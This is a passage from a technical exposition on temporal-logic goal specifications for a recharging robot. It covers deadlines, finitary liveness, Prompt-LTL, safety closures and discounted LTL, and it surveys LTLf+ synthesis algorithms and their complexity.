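Adding a deadline can do much more harm when chance is involved, because it can turn a goal that is met with probability one into a goal that is met with probability zero. Suppose the charger is in a cupboard that the robot has to leave after each charge, and the door jams with probability 1/2 on each attempt to get back in. A robot that keeps trying recharges infinitely often with probability one. If it must also get in within 20 attempts every time, it misses this deadline on each return with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Over infinitely many returns, it therefore misses the deadline at least once with probability one. The same is true for any fixed limit on the number of attempts.

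A slowly growing deadline avoids this. If the nth return may take up to 20 + n attempts, the probability of ever missing a deadline is at most 1/2²¹ + 1/2²² + …, which is less than one in a million. This goal is also closed, but it allows the waits to grow without limit.

The robot also fails permanently if it goes k steps without charging, and the goal then gives it no reason to charge again. "Recharge infinitely often", by contrast, allows any finite number of such lapses.

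### Leaving the bound open

In 1998 Rajeev Alur and Thomas Henzinger proposed a compromise called finitary liveness. In the finitary version of the recharging goal, for some number b, every b consecutive steps must include a charge. The goal doesn't specify b, which can differ between histories. This rules out a robot whose nth gap between charges is 2ⁿ steps, but a robot whose gaps all last ten million steps still passes. One advantage over a fixed deadline is that the goal doesn't depend on how we divide time into steps. If an engineer redefines a step as moving one centimetre instead of one metre, "every 60 steps" becomes a different requirement, but the finitary goal stays the same.

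For each fixed b the goal is closed, so the finitary goal is a countable union of closed goals, which makes it F-sigma. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011) prove in *Finitary Languages* that it is F-sigma-complete. Their reduction starts from the goal of being on the charger at every step from some point on, and repeats the nth step of each history 2ⁿ times. If the robot is off the charger infinitely often, the translated history has longer and longer gaps; otherwise its gaps are bounded.

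The finitary goal is therefore on the same level as the original, but on the F-sigma side instead of the G-delta side. It is also no easier to monitor, since every partial history can still end in success or failure. No finite automaton recognises it, because it agrees with the original on every history that ends in a repeating loop, and two omega-regular goals that agree on all such histories are the same.

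| Version of the recharging goal | Level | Can the gaps keep growing? | Can a monitor detect failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often | G-delta | Yes | No |
| Within some unknown bound | F-sigma | No | No |
| At least once in every k steps | Closed | No | Yes |
| At least once in every k steps, for the first million steps | Finite-horizon | Yes, after the first million steps | Yes |

If there are finitely many labels, any closed goal that guarantees infinitely many charges also sets a deadline for each charge. Suppose such a goal set no deadline for the tenth. Then for every t, some successful history would have fewer than ten charges in its first t steps. By the tree argument used for clopen goals, there would be an infinite history with fewer than ten charges, each of whose beginnings could be extended to a successful history. Because the goal is closed, this infinite history would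 itself be successful, which contradicts the guarantee.

If a finite automaton recognises the closed goal, the deadlines also impose a fixed maximum gap between charges, whether or not the goal's writer intended one. Suppose the automaton has n states and a successful history goes n steps in a row without a charge. The automaton must visit some state twice during that gap, and repeating the steps between the two visits any finite number of times still gives a successful history. Since the goal is closed, repeating them forever also gives a successful history. But that history never charges again, which contradicts the goal's guarantee of recharging, so every gap must be shorter than n steps. Chatterjee and Fijalkow use this argument to prove that the finitary goal is exactly the union of all the closed omega-regular goals that guarantee recharging.

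### One bound for every history

Prompt-LTL is a variant of LTL that adds an operator "promptly p", which means that p holds within k steps, where k is unknown but has to be the same wherever the operator occurs. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) explains that formulas can't negate this operator, because increasing k should only make a formula easier to satisfy.

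*Prompt Delay* (2016) defines games with these formulas so that one value of k has to work for every history the robot's strategy can produce, which is a stronger requirement than the finitary one. Suppose a clerk names a number n at the start, and the charger then becomes available only once every n steps. Each history has a maximum gap, so the robot can meet the finitary goal. But the clerk can name any number, so no k covers all the histories. The prompt requirement therefore applies to the whole set of histories a strategy can produce, like the requirement to act the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and it isn't a goal at any level. Still, a robot that meets it also meets the ordinary closed goal for some value of k.

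The owner doesn't have to find that value by trial and error. The usual method, which *Prompt Delay* adapts to games where one player can wait and see some of the other's moves in advance, has the robot colour each step red or blue:

1. Require the colour to change infinitely often.
2. Replace "promptly charge" with "charge before the colour has changed twice".
3. Solve the resulting game, whose goal is in ordinary LTL.

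If the robot can always charge within k steps, it can win the new game by changing colour every k steps. Conversely, if it can win the new game on a finite graph, it can win with a strategy that uses finite memory. Such a strategy can't keep the same colour for more than some fixed number of steps m, so the robot always charges within 2m steps.

Solving games with Prompt-LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is with LTL goals, so the worst case takes doubly exponential time. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) shows that we can also approximate the smallest workable k within that time.

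### Keeping only the closed part

A looser substitute is the closed part of the goal, as in Alpern and Schneider's theorem. Amjad and colleagues call this the safety closure. It is the strongest closed requirement that the original goal implies, so it still rules out every failure that an overseer could detect. But if the goal is for the robot to make a delivery and stay out of the stairwell until then, the closed part lets it idle forever.

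If the goal is dense, like recharging infinitely often or maintaining a delivery rate, the closed part contains all histories, so it does not constrain the robot's behavior.

The closed part can be more useful in a particular building, where some histories are impossible. If falling down the stairs breaks the parcel, no possible history delivers it intact after a fall. Among the possible histories, the closed part of "eventually deliver the parcel intact" therefore rules out dropping the parcel down the stairs before delivering it.

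Simplifying requirements one at a time can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the robot must eventually dock and stay docked, but must also deliver infinitely often, which it can't do while docked. No history meets both requirements, so the closed part of the combined goal is empty, and an overseer knows from the start that the robot will fail. But each requirement is dense, so if we replace each one with its closed part, every history satisfies both replacements.

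Amjad and colleagues also define a goal's guarantee kernel, the largest open set inside it. The kernel is a stricter substitute for the goal, and an overseer can confirm every success. If the goal is to recharge infinitely often, no partial history guarantees success, so the kernel is empty and a robot can't meet the substitute.

### Closed goals from winning strategies

If the robot has a winning strategy, another way to get a closed goal stricter than the original is to use the set of histories that this strategy can produce. Every history in the set meets the original goal, and the robot can guarantee the new goal by following the strategy. If a history isn't in the set, then at some step the robot departed from the strategy, and no continuation can undo that. The set is therefore closed, even if the original goal is at the tenth level.

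This argument relies on histories recording every move. If the labels hide some moves, the set of label sequences may not be closed. For example, suppose the building can secretly pick any whole number n, and the robot is then silent for n steps and beeps forever after that. As n grows, the resulting sequences converge to permanent silence, which the strategy can't produce.

The sequences do form a closed set if the building has finitely many moves at each step. If every finite beginning of a sequence of labels can occur under the strategy, the partial plays that produce these beginnings form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point. Some infinite play therefore follows the strategy and produces the whole sequence.

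Bojańczyk and colleagues use this argument for games on an infinite binary tree, where a branch shows which way the play turned but not which states it passed through. If the goal depends only on the branch, they replace it with the closed set of branches that a winning strategy can produce. When several histories lead to the same position, the robot picks one and makes the move the original strategy would make after that history. It then visits only positions that the original strategy could reach, so every branch it produces is in the closed set. The robot therefore needs no memory, however complicated the original goal.

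For games whose goal also depends on which states occur infinitely often, Bojańczyk and colleagues conjecture that finite combinations of F-sigma sets can take the place of closed sets. Under this conjecture, if Eve can win, we can shrink the Borel sets in the winning condition to finite combinations of F-sigma sets of bounded complexity, and she can still win. They show that this conjecture is equivalent to their conjecture about finite memory.

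Together with Martin's theorem, the basic argument implies that in every game with a Borel goal, either the robot can guarantee some closed goal contained in the original, or the building can guarantee some closed set of failures. Closed goals that guarantee recharging have a deadline for each charge. So a robot that can guarantee recharging against a building with finitely many moves at each step already meets such deadlines.

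This is circular as a method for simplifying specifications, though. Someone has to find the winning strategy before they can write down the closed goal, so it doesn't make synthesis any easier. The new goal is also specific to one building. If a corridor closes, the robot may no longer be able to follow the strategy, even though it could still achieve the original goal by another route. Any other good strategy counts as a failure from its first different move. The closed goal is more useful after synthesis, when an overseer can raise an alarm as soon as the robot departs from its strategy, although the robot may still be able to achieve the original goal.

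### Scores with a built-in deadline

In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a variant of LTL in which "eventually" and "always" can expire at any step, which amounts to choosing the deadline at random. If the probability of expiring is 0.01 at each step, the average deadline is 100 steps, and a delivery at step n scores 0.99ⁿ, the chance that the requirement hasn't expired by then. This score is one of the continuous scores that Yang and colleagues proved learnable.

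This score ranks histories differently from the original goal and is neither stricter nor looser than it. Like any discounted reward, it can rank a quick delivery that might fail above a slow one that is certain to succeed. For "never enter the stairwell", a robot that falls at step 1,000 scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996, because the prohibition has almost certainly expired by then. A robot that never falls scores 1, which is barely higher.

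Another option is to report the response time instead of setting a limit on it. Henzinger and colleagues consider a server that should answer every request. The maximum response time is the smallest k such that every answer comes within k clock ticks. The owner doesn't have to choose k in advance, and a finite observation is enough to refute any false claim that the maximum is at most v. But if the response times keep growing, the maximum is infinite even though every request gets an answer.

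The average response time is less sensitive to a single slow answer, but it can also be infinite even when every request gets an answer. It is no easier to observe than the original goal, because no finite observation rules out any claim that the average is at least v or at most v.

Scores also have a closed part, which Henzinger and colleagues get by raising each history's score as little as possible to make the score safe. A score is safe if a finite observation can refute any wrong claim that a history's score is at least v. The new score is the limit of the best score still possible after each partial history, as the partial histories get longer. A discounted sum doesn't change, because it is already safe. With the long-run delivery rate, the robot could still deliver at every later step after any partial history, so the new score is 1 for every history and gives no information.

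### Choosing the class when writing the goal

Someone writing a specification in LTLf+ chooses how many partial histories must pass a finite test, and can see from that choice an upper bound on the goal's level. The recharging goal requires infinitely many partial histories to end at the charger. With a deadline, it instead requires all partial histories to have no k steps in a row without a charge.

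The test needs as much care as the quantifier. If every extension of a passing partial history also passes, a goal written in G-delta form is only an open goal. For example, suppose the robot should infinitely often accept a parcel that it later delivers. Requiring infinitely many partial histories to contain an acceptance followed by a delivery is too weak, because after the robot has done this once, every longer partial history passes.

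*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop et al., 2026) deals with this problem while translating LTL into LTLf+. A partial history passes its test only when the last step completes the pattern for the first time from some starting point. Each acceptance can then account for at most one passing partial history, so infinitely many passes require infinitely many acceptances. If the test only required the partial history to end with the delivery, a robot that accepted one parcel and then reported a delivery at every step would still pass infinitely often.

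*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* introduced the language but gave no translation from LTL. Weinhuber and colleagues first rewrite the LTL formula as a combination of the basic classes, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translate each part in linear time. Building a deterministic automaton this way takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as it does for LTL. The advantage is that the intermediate automata read finite sequences, so tools can shrink them to their smallest possible size. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation but leave its use in practical synthesis to future work.

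Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, built the first working synthesis tools for the two languages. They found that lower-level requirements can take much less computation to handle. Suppose the robot must either avoid the stairwell forever and recharge infinitely often, or deliver a parcel and eventually stay docked forever. Whether it has entered the stairwell and whether it has delivered the parcel can each change only once. The game therefore splits into four stages, and play can never return to a stage it has left.

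The algorithm starts with the stage where both events have happened and works backwards. In each stage, it replaces the open and closed requirements with "true" or "false" and solves a game with only the remaining requirements. For example, after a delivery and a fall, the robot only has to dock for good. If it has fallen but hasn't delivered, it fails if it stays in that stage, so it has to reach the next one.

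The older method treats the open and closed requirements as if they were also about what happens infinitely often. On a game graph with n vertices that already records which one-off events have occurred, its worst-case time bound is of order (r + d)! × n^(r+d+2), where r is the number of requirements about infinite repetition and d is the number that are open or closed. The new method's bound is at most of order r! × n^(r+2). With r = 2, d = 6 and n = 1,000, this reduces the bound from about 4 × 10³⁴ to 2 × 10¹². In experiments on a laptop with a time limit of one hour, the new method was often much better, but not always.

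A recharging requirement with a deadline therefore doesn't add to the exponent. But the graph then has to record the time since the last charge, which can multiply n by k, so adding a long deadline can increase the total computation.
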